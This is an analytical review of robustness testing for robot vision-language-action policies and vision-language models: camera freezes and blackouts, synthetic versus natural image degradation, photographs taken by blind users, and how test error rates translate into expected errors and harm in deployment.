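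The time at which a fault began mattered as much as its type. π0.5 failed every attempt when the wrist camera froze at the start, but it still completed 69% of attempts when the camera froze after the gripper had closed. A frozen scene camera severely hurt performance in both cases. One likely reason is that the wrist camera is most useful for grasping, and once the robot holds the object, it needs the scene camera to see where to put it.

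A blackout can still be more likely than a frozen image to make the robot drop an object it is holding. The models switched more often between opening and closing the gripper when the camera was dark. Without position readings, π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7% of attempts when the wrist camera went dark after the gripper closed, compared with 6.7% when it froze. For GR00T, the figures were 42.7% and 6.7%. With position readings, the difference was much smaller. For π0.5, it was six drops against three in 150 attempts, which could be chance.

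#### Why an old image misleads

A robot normally uses new camera images to correct its movements. Suppose its hand is 10 centimetres from a cup, and at each step it moves a fifth of the distance shown in the latest image. With fresh images, it moves 2, then 1.6, then 1.28 centimetres, slowing as it approaches. If the image freezes at the start, the cup always appears 10 centimetres away, so the hand moves 2 centimetres every time. It reaches the cup after five steps and is 10 centimetres past it after ten.

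VLAs are far more complicated, but their movements fit the same pattern. Suh and colleagues compared the direction of each commanded movement with the direction under clean images, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. With a frozen wrist camera, the typical value for π0.5 was 1.00 during the first second and −0.10 between 2.5 and 4 seconds after the start. With a dark wrist camera, it fell only from 0.99 to 0.74.

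A black image can cause errors, partly because it looks unlike anything in training, but it doesn't give the robot a false position for the cup. The models also moved less when the scene camera was dark. A frozen image looks normal and was accurate when the camera took it, so the robot can keep making full-sized movements based on an outdated view.

Position readings should reveal that a camera has frozen, because they change while the picture stays the same. But they helped the models much more when a camera blacked out than when it froze. With a frozen wrist camera, π0.5 disturbed objects slightly more often with position readings (42.7%) than without them (37.3%), so access to correct information was not enough to stop the model from relying on an outdated image.

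In another test, Suh and colleagues hid only the objects from one camera, leaving the rest of its picture and the simulated physics unchanged. Hiding them from the wrist camera reduced success to between 0 and 2.7%, although the scene camera still showed them. Position readings didn't help, since they describe the robot and not the objects. The readings did help when the researchers hid parts of the robot. With the arm and palm hidden from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 63% of attempts with position readings and 19% without.

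#### Ten trials on a real robot

Suh and colleagues repeated part of the study with π0.5 on a real WidowX robot arm, which had to put a block in a bowl. They ran ten trials per condition, with every fault present from the start.

| Camera input | Successes with position readings |
|---|---|
| Clean | 10 of 10 |
| Scene camera dark | 9 of 10 |
| Scene camera frozen | 5 of 10 |
| Wrist camera dark | 0 of 10 |
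| Wrist camera frozen | 0 of 10 |

These trials confirmed that the wrist camera is critical and that a robot can complete a task unsafely. In two of the nine successes with a dark scene camera, the robot touched something it should not have. It never succeeded when either scene-camera fault was combined with missing position readings.

In simulation, freezes brought the joints close to their limits much more often than blackouts did, but the real robot showed no consistent difference. A dark scene camera was also far less harmful in the real trials than in simulation, although the two used different robots and tasks. The real trials offer little evidence about joint speed, because the controller limited the size of each commanded movement.

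Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Nine successes are compatible with a true rate of 60 to 98%, five successes with 24 to 76%, and no successes with 0 to 28%. The apparent difference between a dark and a frozen scene camera could therefore be due to chance. The operator also ended some failed trials early, which left less time for anything to go wrong.

#### Repairs that raise success and harm

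The first of two remedies that Suh and colleagues tried on π0.5 was to black out one camera in 20% of the training examples. When that was the scene camera, success with a dark scene camera rose from 22% to 94%, and success with a frozen one rose from 3% to 53%, an average of two training runs that gave 45% and 61%. Blacking out the wrist camera in training helped less with freezes, raising success from 0% to 30%. When the model had no position readings, this training left success at zero and increased contact with other objects from 5.9% to 10.0% of the time.

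The second remedy needs no training. When an image is completely black or exactly repeats the previous one, software replaces its features with the average features of normal images. When the scene camera was dark, this raised the success rate from 23% to 65%, but the share of attempts in which an object was disturbed also doubled, from 6.7% to 13.3%. A robot that moves more can complete more tasks, but it also has more chances to hit something. When a wrist-camera fault began around the moment of grasping, the replacement reduced successes from 115 to 76 out of 150 in a blackout and from 103 to 71 in a freeze.

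### Faults that leave the image unchanged

Training on damaged images prepares a robot for faults that it can see. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, also tested faults that do not alter the image at all. They kept the LIBERO tasks the same and changed only the robot's equipment and its setup, in 11 ways and at five severities. Some changes, such as a shifted camera, are visible in the images. Four are not:

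- a calibration error that rotates the direction of every movement
- movements that are too strong or too weak
- a controller that runs faster or slower than in training
- noise in the robot's position readings

The first three change how the robot carries out its commands, so only the noise is a controlled degradation of an input. Cui and colleagues tested nine VLAs with 500 attempts per condition, or 881,500 attempts in total. They also checked that, in every condition, one of the models or a controller with information about the fault could still do the task. This serves the same purpose as checking that a question about a blurred photograph can still be answered.

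Average success for the eight models tested on every group of tasks fell from 93% with the normal setup to 77% at the middle severity and 51% at the highest. At the middle severity, moving the scene camera reduced success the most, to 45%.

The test of visual training compares OpenVLA-OFT with OFT-Plus, which has the same design but was trained further on the changes in *LIBERO-Plus*, including new camera angles.

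| Change to the robot | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera turned | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Scene camera moved | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Movement direction rotated | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Movement too strong or weak | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Controller speed changed | 66.1% | 65.3% |

The extra training helped with the camera changes but made almost no difference to the faults that leave the image unchanged. The result comes from one pair of models in simulation, but it makes sense, because training on tilted images doesn't teach a robot what to do when its arm moves in a slightly different direction from the one it commanded.

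How a model expresses its movements may matter more. X-VLA, which gives the arm a target position instead of a small change from its current position, succeeded in 96.8% of attempts with rotated movements, close to its normal 97.6%. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the robot keep correcting its remaining error, while errors in small changes can add up.

RobustVLA, another 2026 method, trains VLAs against disturbances in several kinds of input, not just images. This covers more faults, but a rotated movement would still need a separate test because it is not an input disturbance.

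Adding noise to the position readings barely changed the average success rate, which was 93.1% with the noise and 93.2% without it. The robots in LIBERO-RIG had two working cameras that showed where their arms were. Suh and colleagues found that the position readings helped VLAs a great deal when a camera went dark. Testing one fault at a time can therefore make a backup sensor look useless, because the sensors it backs up are still working.

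### Designing the test for a moving system

MultiCorrupt and nuScenes-R use recorded drives, so a detector's errors do not change later frames. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the recorded car does not brake late or swerve as a result. These recordings are suitable for comparing detectors, but they cannot show how errors build up when they change how the car drives and what its sensors record next.

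In Suh and colleagues' simulations, a robot's commands were nearly the same for the first second after its camera froze as they were with a working camera. A test that checked only the next few movements from recorded images would have missed the problem. Detecting it requires running the robot long enough for the real scene to differ noticeably from the frozen image.

The fault should start at an event in the task rather than at a fixed time, because after three seconds one robot may still be reaching for a cup while another is already carrying it. Suh and colleagues waited until the gripper had stayed nearly closed for three steps, then added a random delay of up to half a second. Their trigger could also fire when the gripper had closed on nothing, so a study of dropped objects should report how many robots were holding something, as theirs did.

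Harm also depends on how long the robot runs. If a robot has a 1% chance of hitting something in each second, the chance of a collision is about 6% in a successful attempt that takes 6 seconds and about 10% in a failed one that runs for the full 11. Comparing attempts over the same number of seconds after the fault removes this difference, but a short window can miss harm that develops slowly. Over the whole attempt, π0.5's joints were more likely to exceed their speed limits when the wrist camera froze than when it blacked out, but not in the first 2.5 seconds after the fault. A study should therefore report harm over both a fixed window and the full attempt.

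Finally, the scoring needs to give credit for stopping safely. A success rate counts a robot that halts when its camera freezes the same as one that knocks cups off the table, just as ordinary accuracy counts a justified "I cannot tell" as a wrong answer. Researchers can separate these cases by counting four outcomes: success or failure, each with or without harm. Stopping can also cause harm, for example when a robot is holding something heavy or a car is in moving traffic, so researchers have to define a safe response for each task before testing.

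## Whether artificial degradation predicts behaviour on naturally poor input

Software generated most of the fog, blur and frozen frames in the vehicle and robot tests, and most of the degraded images in tests of VLMs. Xing and colleagues describe their noise, blur and fog as reflecting real conditions, but they generated all of it with a software library. *CLEAR* (2026) introduces a benchmark with 16 "real-world" corruption types, meaning that software adds imitations of real faults, such as a dirty lens, to existing images.

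Whether artificial degradation is a good enough substitute for the real kind depends on what a researcher wants to learn. Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly on sharp photographs and model B answers 80%. Software blur lowers these scores to 70% and 60%, while real camera shake lowers them to 50% and 40%. A test with software blur would rank the models correctly but show only half the accuracy loss. Both results could occur whether or not the two kinds of blur look alike, so appearance, accuracy loss and ranking need separate tests.

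### Similar images, different errors

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, which introduced MLLM-IC, includes a small test of appearance. It added motion blur to 4,913 sharp images from RealBlur, a collection that also contains photographs with real blur. It then compared the sets using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A neural network turns each image into a list of features, and the FID compares the averages of two sets and how their features vary:

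$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is a set's average feature list and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix. Two sets with the same averages and covariances have a distance of zero.

The distance between real and software blur was 15.9, compared with 22.9 between sharp images and real blur and 26.8 between sharp images and software blur. The paper calls this a "faithful approximation" of real effects, but 15.9 is about 70% of the distance between sharp images and real blur. Comparing two halves of the real set would show how low the distance can go with this many images. The test also covers only one kind of blur at one severity.

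Even an FID of zero between artificially and naturally degraded images would not show that models make the same errors on both. The FID compares features from a network trained to recognise objects, and two kinds of blur can produce almost the same features even if only one leaves a phone number readable. It also describes whole sets of images, whereas an induced error depends on how the degradation changed the evidence in one image.

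A direct test would ask a VLM the same questions about sharp, naturally blurred and software-blurred versions of each scene. A planned extension of MLLM-IC is close to this. It would add real photographs with noise, blur and bad weather. GPT-4o would write the questions, and people would correct the wrong answers.

### Rankings of image classifiers

The best-known evidence against synthetic tests comes from image classifiers from 2020 and earlier. Taori and colleagues tested 204 of them under 213 conditions, some synthetic and some natural. They could not compare scores directly, because a classifier that does well on ordinary photographs usually does well on other sets too. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% on a shifted set and another from 90% to 76%. The second model still scores higher on the shifted set, although it lost almost three times as much accuracy.

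They therefore calculated effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted set beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ gives the usual shifted accuracy for a model with a given standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues fitted it to 78 classifiers trained without any special robustness method. If classifiers that score 80% on the standard set usually score 68% on the shifted set, a classifier that scores 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

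A robustness method can have positive effective robustness and still not be useful, because it may lower accuracy on both sets. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but this training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 classifiers on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy relative robustness and recommend reporting it alongside effective robustness.

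They then compared effective robustness under software corruptions with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to match the ImageNet test set. The correlation was only 0.24, so robustness to corruptions accounted for about 6% of the variation in robustness on the new photographs. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

These figures are good evidence that a high score on ImageNet-C does not make a classifier robust in general. They are weaker evidence about naturally poor input, because the photographs in ImageNetV2 are not damaged. Software blur might predict the effect of real blur very well without predicting results on ImageNetV2. There was also little effective robustness on ImageNetV2 to predict, since even the outliers that the paper highlights gained only about 1 to 2 points.

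Taori and colleagues averaged many corruptions and acknowledge that individual ones may be better predictors. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur were more closely related to some natural shifts, but training on them did not make classifiers substantially more robust to those shifts. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix, two training methods that alter images by software, worked better, giving an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

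#### Choosing a more predictive set of corruptions

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, replied that whether a benchmark predicts robustness to natural shifts depends on which corruptions it contains. They trained classifiers on 40 corruptions to test whether training on one, such as a kind of noise, also made a classifier better at handling another, such as blur. They used the results to sort the corruptions into six categories, including blurs, colour distortions and changes in lighting.

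They then drew thousands of random selections from these categories. For each one, they correlated the accuracy losses of 21 classifiers with the same classifiers' losses on five natural sets. The average correlation depended on three properties of the selection:

- **Number of categories:** six corruptions drawn from two categories gave a correlation of 0.67, and six drawn from all six categories gave 0.72.
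- **Balance:** twelve corruptions spread evenly over the categories gave 0.74, and the most uneven selections gave 0.68.
- **Size:** with all six categories equally represented, going from 6 to 18 corruptions raised the correlation from 0.72 to 0.75.

Two existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, had average correlations of 0.70 and 0.65. On ImageNetV2 alone, however, their correlations were 0.86 and 0.92, higher than the new selections' 0.79. Laugros and colleagues could not explain this exception.

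Their results support the sensible rule that a benchmark should not include six kinds of noise and only one colour change. But the gains are modest and all come from the same 21 classifiers and five natural datasets, so the rule should be tested on new ones. Those datasets also include sketches and artistic renditions, which are unusual images but not poor photographs.

The reply does not refute the correlation of 0.24 either. Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy, whereas effective robustness adjusts for accuracy on ordinary photographs. They say their classifiers had comparable accuracy on such photographs, but the set ranges from the small ResNet-18 to the much larger ResNeXt-101.

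### Bad weather and driving photographs

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic and natural degradation more closely, using semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. They took models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, and tested them on other Cityscapes images to which they had added 15 corruptions, all at severity 3 of 5. They also tested the models on ACDC, which contains driving photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow. They scored the models on how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones.

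| Software degradation | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The correlation of 0.759 is not enough to support Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers do not need to photograph bad conditions. They correlated the raw scores, so part of the agreement may only mean that better models do better on both sets. A reliable proxy would have to predict the models' ACDC scores better than their scores on clear-weather photographs do.

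The correlation also does not measure the size of the loss. If every model lost 10 points in artificial snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation could still be perfect. Someone could use artificial snow to choose between models, but not to estimate how well the chosen one would work in real snow.

The results for single conditions show that a corruption's name can be a poor guide to the real condition it predicts. Artificial frost, which lays a semi-transparent picture of frost over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Brightness matched night poorly, which is less surprising because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. None of the 15 corruptions imitates rain.

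Artificial snow had the highest correlation, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that it looks different from real snow to a person. A corruption can therefore be useful for ranking models even if it looks unrealistic. These findings come from segmentation models trained on one set of street scenes and may not hold for a VLM answering questions about a snowy road.

### Real light and camera settings

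Real weather changes the scene as well as the image, so it is hard to find a clean version of the same picture. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, solved this by photographing images displayed on a large screen in a dark room. They switched the ceiling lamps on or off and varied the camera's light sensitivity (ISO), shutter speed and aperture. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs of 2,000 original images. The degradation happened when the camera took the picture, but every photograph still has a clean original and known settings.

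A standard ResNet-50 classifier was right on 86.3% of the originals, 50.2% of the photographs taken with 27 combinations of manual settings, and 32.2% of those taken with automatic exposure. With the best manual settings for each lighting condition, it reached 80.1%. Baek and colleagues point out that the camera's automatic mode is designed to produce pictures that people like. A bright screen in a dark room may also have skewed its light meter's reading, which would make the automatic results worse than in ordinary use.

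Accuracy on the originals did not reliably predict these losses. EfficientNet-B0 fell from 88.1% on the originals to 51.4% with automatic exposure, while ResNet-152 fell from 87.6% to 41.1%.

#### When training helps on synthetic images only

Baek and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 in several ways and tested each version on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES. They trained the "basic" version on images with changed colours and tones, and added DeepAugment and AugMix for the "heavy" version.

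| Training | Originals | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Basic software changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Heavy software changes | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Crops, flips and real photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Heavy changes and real photographs | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

With only crops and flips, the classifier lost about 35 points on the software corruptions in ImageNet-C and 36 on the real photographs in ImageNet-ES. The heavy software changes then raised its ImageNet-C score by 5.7 points over the basic version but lowered its ImageNet-ES score by 1.3. This suggests that the classifier had different weaknesses on the two sets, so the similar losses did not show that the software corruptions were a good substitute for the real photographs.

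The 1.3-point drop is small and might not reappear in another training run. The lack of a gain matters more, because a developer who relied on ImageNet-C would have expected a clear improvement. Training with real photographs raised the ImageNet-ES score by about 6 points, but those photographs were taken in the same room as the test photographs, so part of the gain may come from learning what pictures in that room look like.

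ImageNet-ES has other limits as a stand-in for everyday photography. A screen gives off light, while most objects reflect it, and a flat picture casts no shadows. Baek and colleagues recommend using real objects or printed photographs instead. Some of the manual camera settings make the picture too dark or too bright to recognise, so an average over all settings does not represent typical use.

#### Results for CLIP

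*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP chooses among given labels, whereas the VLMs in most of these studies write answers. Its accuracy fell from 87.6% on the original images to 49.0% on ImageNet-ES with automatic exposure and 37.7% on ImageNet-ES Diverse, a later set, introduced in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), with more varied lighting.

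Im and colleagues then tested several methods that use altered copies of each test image to adapt CLIP to that image. Adding software changes in hue, saturation and brightness to the copies nearly always made the results worse. One method's score on ImageNet-ES, for example, fell from 55.7% to 49.7%. They conclude that digital changes can't fully reproduce the effects of a camera's settings.

That may be true, but this experiment tests whether software changes help a model cope with bad photographs, not whether they cause the same errors that bad photographs do. A better comparison would use software to make the originals as dark as the real photographs and check whether CLIP failed on the same ones.

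Their other result is stronger evidence about the cause of the losses. When CLIP combined its predictions from several photographs of the same picture, selected from the 27 manual settings, its accuracy on ImageNet-ES rose to 87.9%, about the same as on the originals. Most of the missing information was therefore available in the room, but the automatic photographs did not record it in a form that CLIP could use.

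### Photographs taken by blind people

Blind people use VLMs to identify things at home, but they can't check whether their photographs are sharp or show the whole object. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) tested four VLMs on VizWiz photographs of packaged products. VizWiz is a collection of photographs taken by blind people. Five crowdworkers had already captioned each photograph and marked any problems with its quality.

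Garg and colleagues kept photographs that at least three of the five workers could caption. They selected 729 with no quality problems and 1,130 in which at least four workers had seen a problem. A model's caption counted as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety without a serious error. This standard is strict, but the details matter to users. One person in their survey of 86 blind and low-vision people said that an AI tool had identified canned pears as peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic.

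| Problem in the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Several problems | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| All poor photographs | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

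These are the clearest results here for VLMs that answer in text. All four models did much worse on poor photographs, although people could still identify the products. Of the two open models, Molmo scored slightly higher than Llama on good photographs but 8 points lower on poor ones, and it did especially badly when the product was rotated. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

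The two groups show different products, so the fall from 98.5% to 74.9% cannot be attributed to image quality alone. For example, 46% of the good photographs showed only a rounded label, such as on a can, compared with 25% of the poor ones. Garg and colleagues also removed even mildly distorted pictures from the good group and left out many borderline cases, which makes the contrast larger than it would be between typical photographs.

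Two photographs of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, come close to a proper pair. All four models failed to identify the box in the first photograph, which was blurred, turned by 90 degrees and missing half of the first letter. In the second, the box was in nearly the same position but the whole letter was visible, and three of the four models got it right. A small error in framing can evidently change a model's answer when the picture is already poor.

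The selection makes the results too optimistic in another way, because it excludes photographs that most workers could not caption and products that the researchers could not identify. Excluding them is reasonable for a test that needs a right answer, but such photographs are common. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier study of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages in which only 46% were legible.

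#### Comparing them with software degradation

About 59% of the poor photographs had several problems, whereas most synthetic benchmarks apply one degradation at a time. GPT-4.1 was right on 82.8% of the photographs with a single problem and 69.4% of those with more. A test with only single degradations would probably underestimate the loss of accuracy on photographs like these, even if it reproduced each problem perfectly.

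Agarwal and Mowar, in *Shifted Reality*, used software to degrade photographs from VizWiz and showed them to GPT-4V. They found no harmful changes in its answers after blurring or darkening 16 photographs. When they turned a picture of a Hulk toy upside down, the model called the toy the Green Goblin. When they cropped the calorie count out of a picture of a drink, the model still gave the right number, apparently from its language prior.

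The results for blur look very different from those of Garg and colleagues, who found that GPT-4.1 scored about 20 points lower on blurred photographs. Perhaps the software blur was too mild or left more text readable than real blur does. But Agarwal and Mowar chose their few photographs by hand and asked different questions, so the contrast may have nothing to do with the kind of blur.

Similar losses on artificially degraded and naturally poor input are weak evidence that one predicts the other, unless the severity of the artificial degradation was first set by some independent measure. On the reduced version of MLLM-IC, software blur lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by 14.4 points. Blurred photographs taken by blind people lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 16.7 points. These losses are close, but a stronger software blur would have produced a larger loss.

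#### Other evidence on VLMs

Some VLM studies use "natural" for shifts that have little to do with poor photographs. In *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested four LLaVA models under 34 synthetic and 27 natural shifts, and found that performance fell as the shifts became larger. But their natural shifts used different pictures, questions translated into other languages, or both, so the results cannot show whether software blur predicts the effect of camera shake.

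*Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) looked in seven VLMs for the layer by which a model has largely finished using its internal record of the image, so that replacing that record with one from a gray picture has much less effect. On 543 real photographs taken in low light, the five models tested reached this point 2.25 to 2.57 layers earlier than predicted from the paper's synthetic tests. According to the paper, the replacement itself may have caused the difference, and there are no clean versions of the photographs to check this against.

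### Testing VLMs on matched photographs

Neither the photographs by blind people nor those taken in low light come with a software-degraded copy of a clean original. A study could fill this gap with ordinary products and a phone:

1. Photograph each of 300 products once with a steady camera and twice while moving it. Ask the same question about every photograph, and have people check that the blurred ones are still readable.
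2. Blur the steady photographs by software. Choose the strength on a separate set of products, by matching how much small print people can still read. Do not use the accuracy of a model in the comparison, because that would build in the agreement.
3. Compare the average loss under real and software blur for each model.
4. Count how many products cause errors under both. If real and software blur each cause errors on 60 of the 300 products, they would share about 12 by chance. Sharing 45 would be good evidence that the software reproduces the specific errors as well as the average loss.
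5. Make the same count for the two real blurs. They will not cause exactly the same errors either, and their overlap shows the most that anyone could expect from the software.

Comparing rankings requires more models than the other steps. Two unrelated tests would put four models in the same order one time in 24, so matching rankings of four VLMs would be weak evidence. With 20 or more models, a researcher could calculate effective robustness under artificial and natural blur and check whether the results still agree after accounting for ordinary accuracy.

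Artificial rotation and cropping probably need less checking against naturally poor photographs than artificial blur or darkness. Rotating a photograph in software gives nearly the same picture as rotating the camera, so a simple synthetic test could confirm whether Molmo's trouble with rotated products is real. The effects of camera shake and low light depend on how the camera moves and how much light reaches the sensor, which software can only estimate from a finished photograph.

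## From a test result to a claim about deployment

A robustness test produces an error rate for each condition, such as sharp photographs or dark ones. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model needs a single rate for the inputs it will receive, which depends on how common each condition is. If condition $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of the inputs and the model's error rate under it is $e_c$, the expected error rate is

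$$E = \sum_c w_c\, e_c.$$

Suppose an app answers questions about photographs that people take with their phones, and a test has given these results:

| Condition | Share of inputs | Error rate | Errors per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 5% | 450 |
| Mildly blurred | 8% | 12% | 96 |
| Very dark | 2% | 40% | 80 |

The app gets 626 of every 10,000 questions wrong, or about 6.3%. A plain average of the three error rates gives 19%, because very dark photographs count for a third of that average but make up only a fiftieth of all inputs. Benchmarks usually report plain averages over their corruptions and severities. These averages are useful for comparing models, but they don't predict how often a model will fail in use.

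For test error rates to apply in deployment, "mildly blurred" has to mean the same amount of blur in both settings, and the test items can't have been chosen because the model failed on them. The content of the images also matters. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 18 systems on questions that require reading and reasoning about text in images. Under its most harmful corruption, the average system kept 83% of its clean accuracy on material such as documents, receipts and street signs, but only 68% on charts, tables and geometry diagrams. An app used mainly for charts therefore needs error rates measured on charts.

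### When the frequencies are guesses

Before launch, a developer may have to guess the frequencies. Repeating the calculation with several plausible mixes shows how much the guess matters:

| Clean | Mildly blurred | Very dark | Expected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 6.3% |
| 80% | 15% | 5% | 7.8% |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 19.7% |

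Across the first four rows, the share of very dark photographs rises twentyfold, but the expected error rate less than doubles. The last row could describe someone who works at night. This person would get a wrong answer to one question in five, and an average over all users would not show that error rate.

After launch, developers can estimate the share of very dark photographs from logged inputs instead of guessing it. If 10 of 500 randomly chosen inputs are very dark, the true share is probably between 1.1% and 3.6%. Across that range, if the share of clean photographs falls as the dark share rises, the expected error rate rises only from 5.9% to 6.8%. But the number of errors on dark photographs more than triples, which matters if those errors are serious.

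The error rates are estimates too. With 400 test questions per condition and frequencies from a log of 500 inputs, the expected error rate has a 95% interval of about 4.3 to 8.3%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the clean photographs, because they make up most of the logged inputs. Testing more dark photographs would barely narrow the interval, although it would give a better estimate of the app's error rate on dark photographs.

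### When rare conditions cause most of the harm

An error rate counts a misread soup label the same as a missed pedestrian. To estimate harm, multiply each term by $h_c$, the average harm that an error does under that condition:

$$H = \sum_c w_c\, e_c\, h_c.$$

Suppose the same frequencies and error rates describe a system that warns drivers about people on the road, and that a missed warning in the dark does 20 times as much harm as one in better conditions, because the driver is less likely to see the person. For every 10,000 inputs, the 80 errors in the dark cause 1,600 units of harm, while the other 546 errors cause 546. Very dark inputs make up 2% of the total and cause 13% of the errors, but 75% of the harm. If the ratio were 10 instead of 20, they would still cause 59% of the harm.

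Bad conditions also tend to last. If 2% of a fleet's video frames are foggy, this may be because 2% of trips are foggy from start to finish. People on those trips face the error rate for fog, so the fleet's average error rate is a poor estimate of their risk.

### Several faults at once

A test that applies one degradation at a time does not measure accuracy on photographs that are both blurred and dark. A study can estimate that accuracy by adding the losses. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% with blur and to 70% in the dark, this predicts 60% for both. The study can instead multiply the shares of accuracy that remain, which gives 90% × (80/90) × (70/90), or about 62%. A measured accuracy of 61% would be better than the first prediction and worse than the second, so a study should choose its rule before looking at the results.

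The combined loss can be larger than either rule predicts, because two mild degradations may each leave a letter readable but together make it illegible. It can also be smaller, because a second degradation does little further damage once the first has reduced the model to guessing.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 disagree on whether combined degradations reduce performance by more than the sum of their separate effects. In SnapBench, the combined loss exceeded that sum, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less from visual noise and deleted words together than from either alone. Neither comparison is reliable. On blind people's photographs with several problems, GPT-4.1 lost 29 points, less than the 35-point sum of its separate losses from blur and framing, but the groups of photographs showed different products.

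Cheng and colleagues also tested combined corruptions, but they called this an "initial attempt" and didn't claim to simulate real damage. None of these studies provides a reliable rule for calculating the combined loss from the loss each corruption causes alone, so researchers need to test the combinations that are common in their own logs.

#### Faults with a common cause

Faults often occur together because they have the same cause. Suppose a car's camera fails on 1% of trips and its laser scanner also fails on 1%. If the failures were unrelated, both would fail on one trip in 10,000. But if half of each sensor's failures happen in heavy rain that disables both, the sensors fail together on about one trip in 200, which is 50 times as often.

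*MSC-Bench* (2025) defines six pairs of simultaneous faults, each combining a crashed camera or lost camera frames with one of three laser-scanner faults. These pairs test whether a detector can cope with both faults at once, but a crashed camera and interference in a laser scanner need not have a common cause. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) comes closer to the rain example. It introduces FADE, a tool that injects sensor faults into the Apollo driving system and searches for situations where they cause safety violations.

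Rain on both the camera lens and the laser scanner led to an average of 38.7 violations, compared with 25.8 for an existing benchmark's version of rain. Mist led to only 0.2. These counts can't show whether the effects of rain on the two sensors add up, which would require testing rain on each sensor separately. They also don't estimate how often violations would occur on the road, since FADE looks for failures.

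In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier work and concluded that it treats combined faults "only marginally". They released 94 routines for simulating faults in cameras, laser scanners and radar, and their classification has a separate category for faults that interact. Their examples show what the faulty data looks like, but not how much it harms a driving system.

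### Changes outside the test

Software may resize, crop and compress a photograph before the model receives it. Tan found, as did Saxena and colleagues, that resampling or re-saving an image alone can change a model's answers. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* cites work by Ramos and colleagues showing that traces of how an image was captured and processed can dominate a model's predictions. An app update that shrinks images before upload can therefore invalidate an old test result even if the camera and the model stay the same.

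Gradual drift is easy to miss because no single day looks unusual. Possenti and colleagues cite studies in which temperature shifted the calibration of laser scanners and radars. If a scanner's angle drifts by 0.1 degrees a month, a point 50 metres away appears to move by about 9 centimetres between monthly checks, but by almost 90 centimetres over ten months. Each check should therefore compare the sensor with its condition at launch, not with its condition the previous month.

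Users also respond to errors, whereas most benchmarks ask each question once. Suppose 100 people each photograph something in the dark and the app gets 40 answers wrong. If 25 of those 40 people notice and take a new photograph with the light on, at the clean error rate of 5%, about 16 people end up with a wrong answer. The error rate is then 33% per photograph but 16% per person. A blind user may not be able to tell that the picture was dark and so has less reason to try again. Other users may change the question from "What does this label say?" to "Is this soup or beans?", which is easier to answer from a poor picture.

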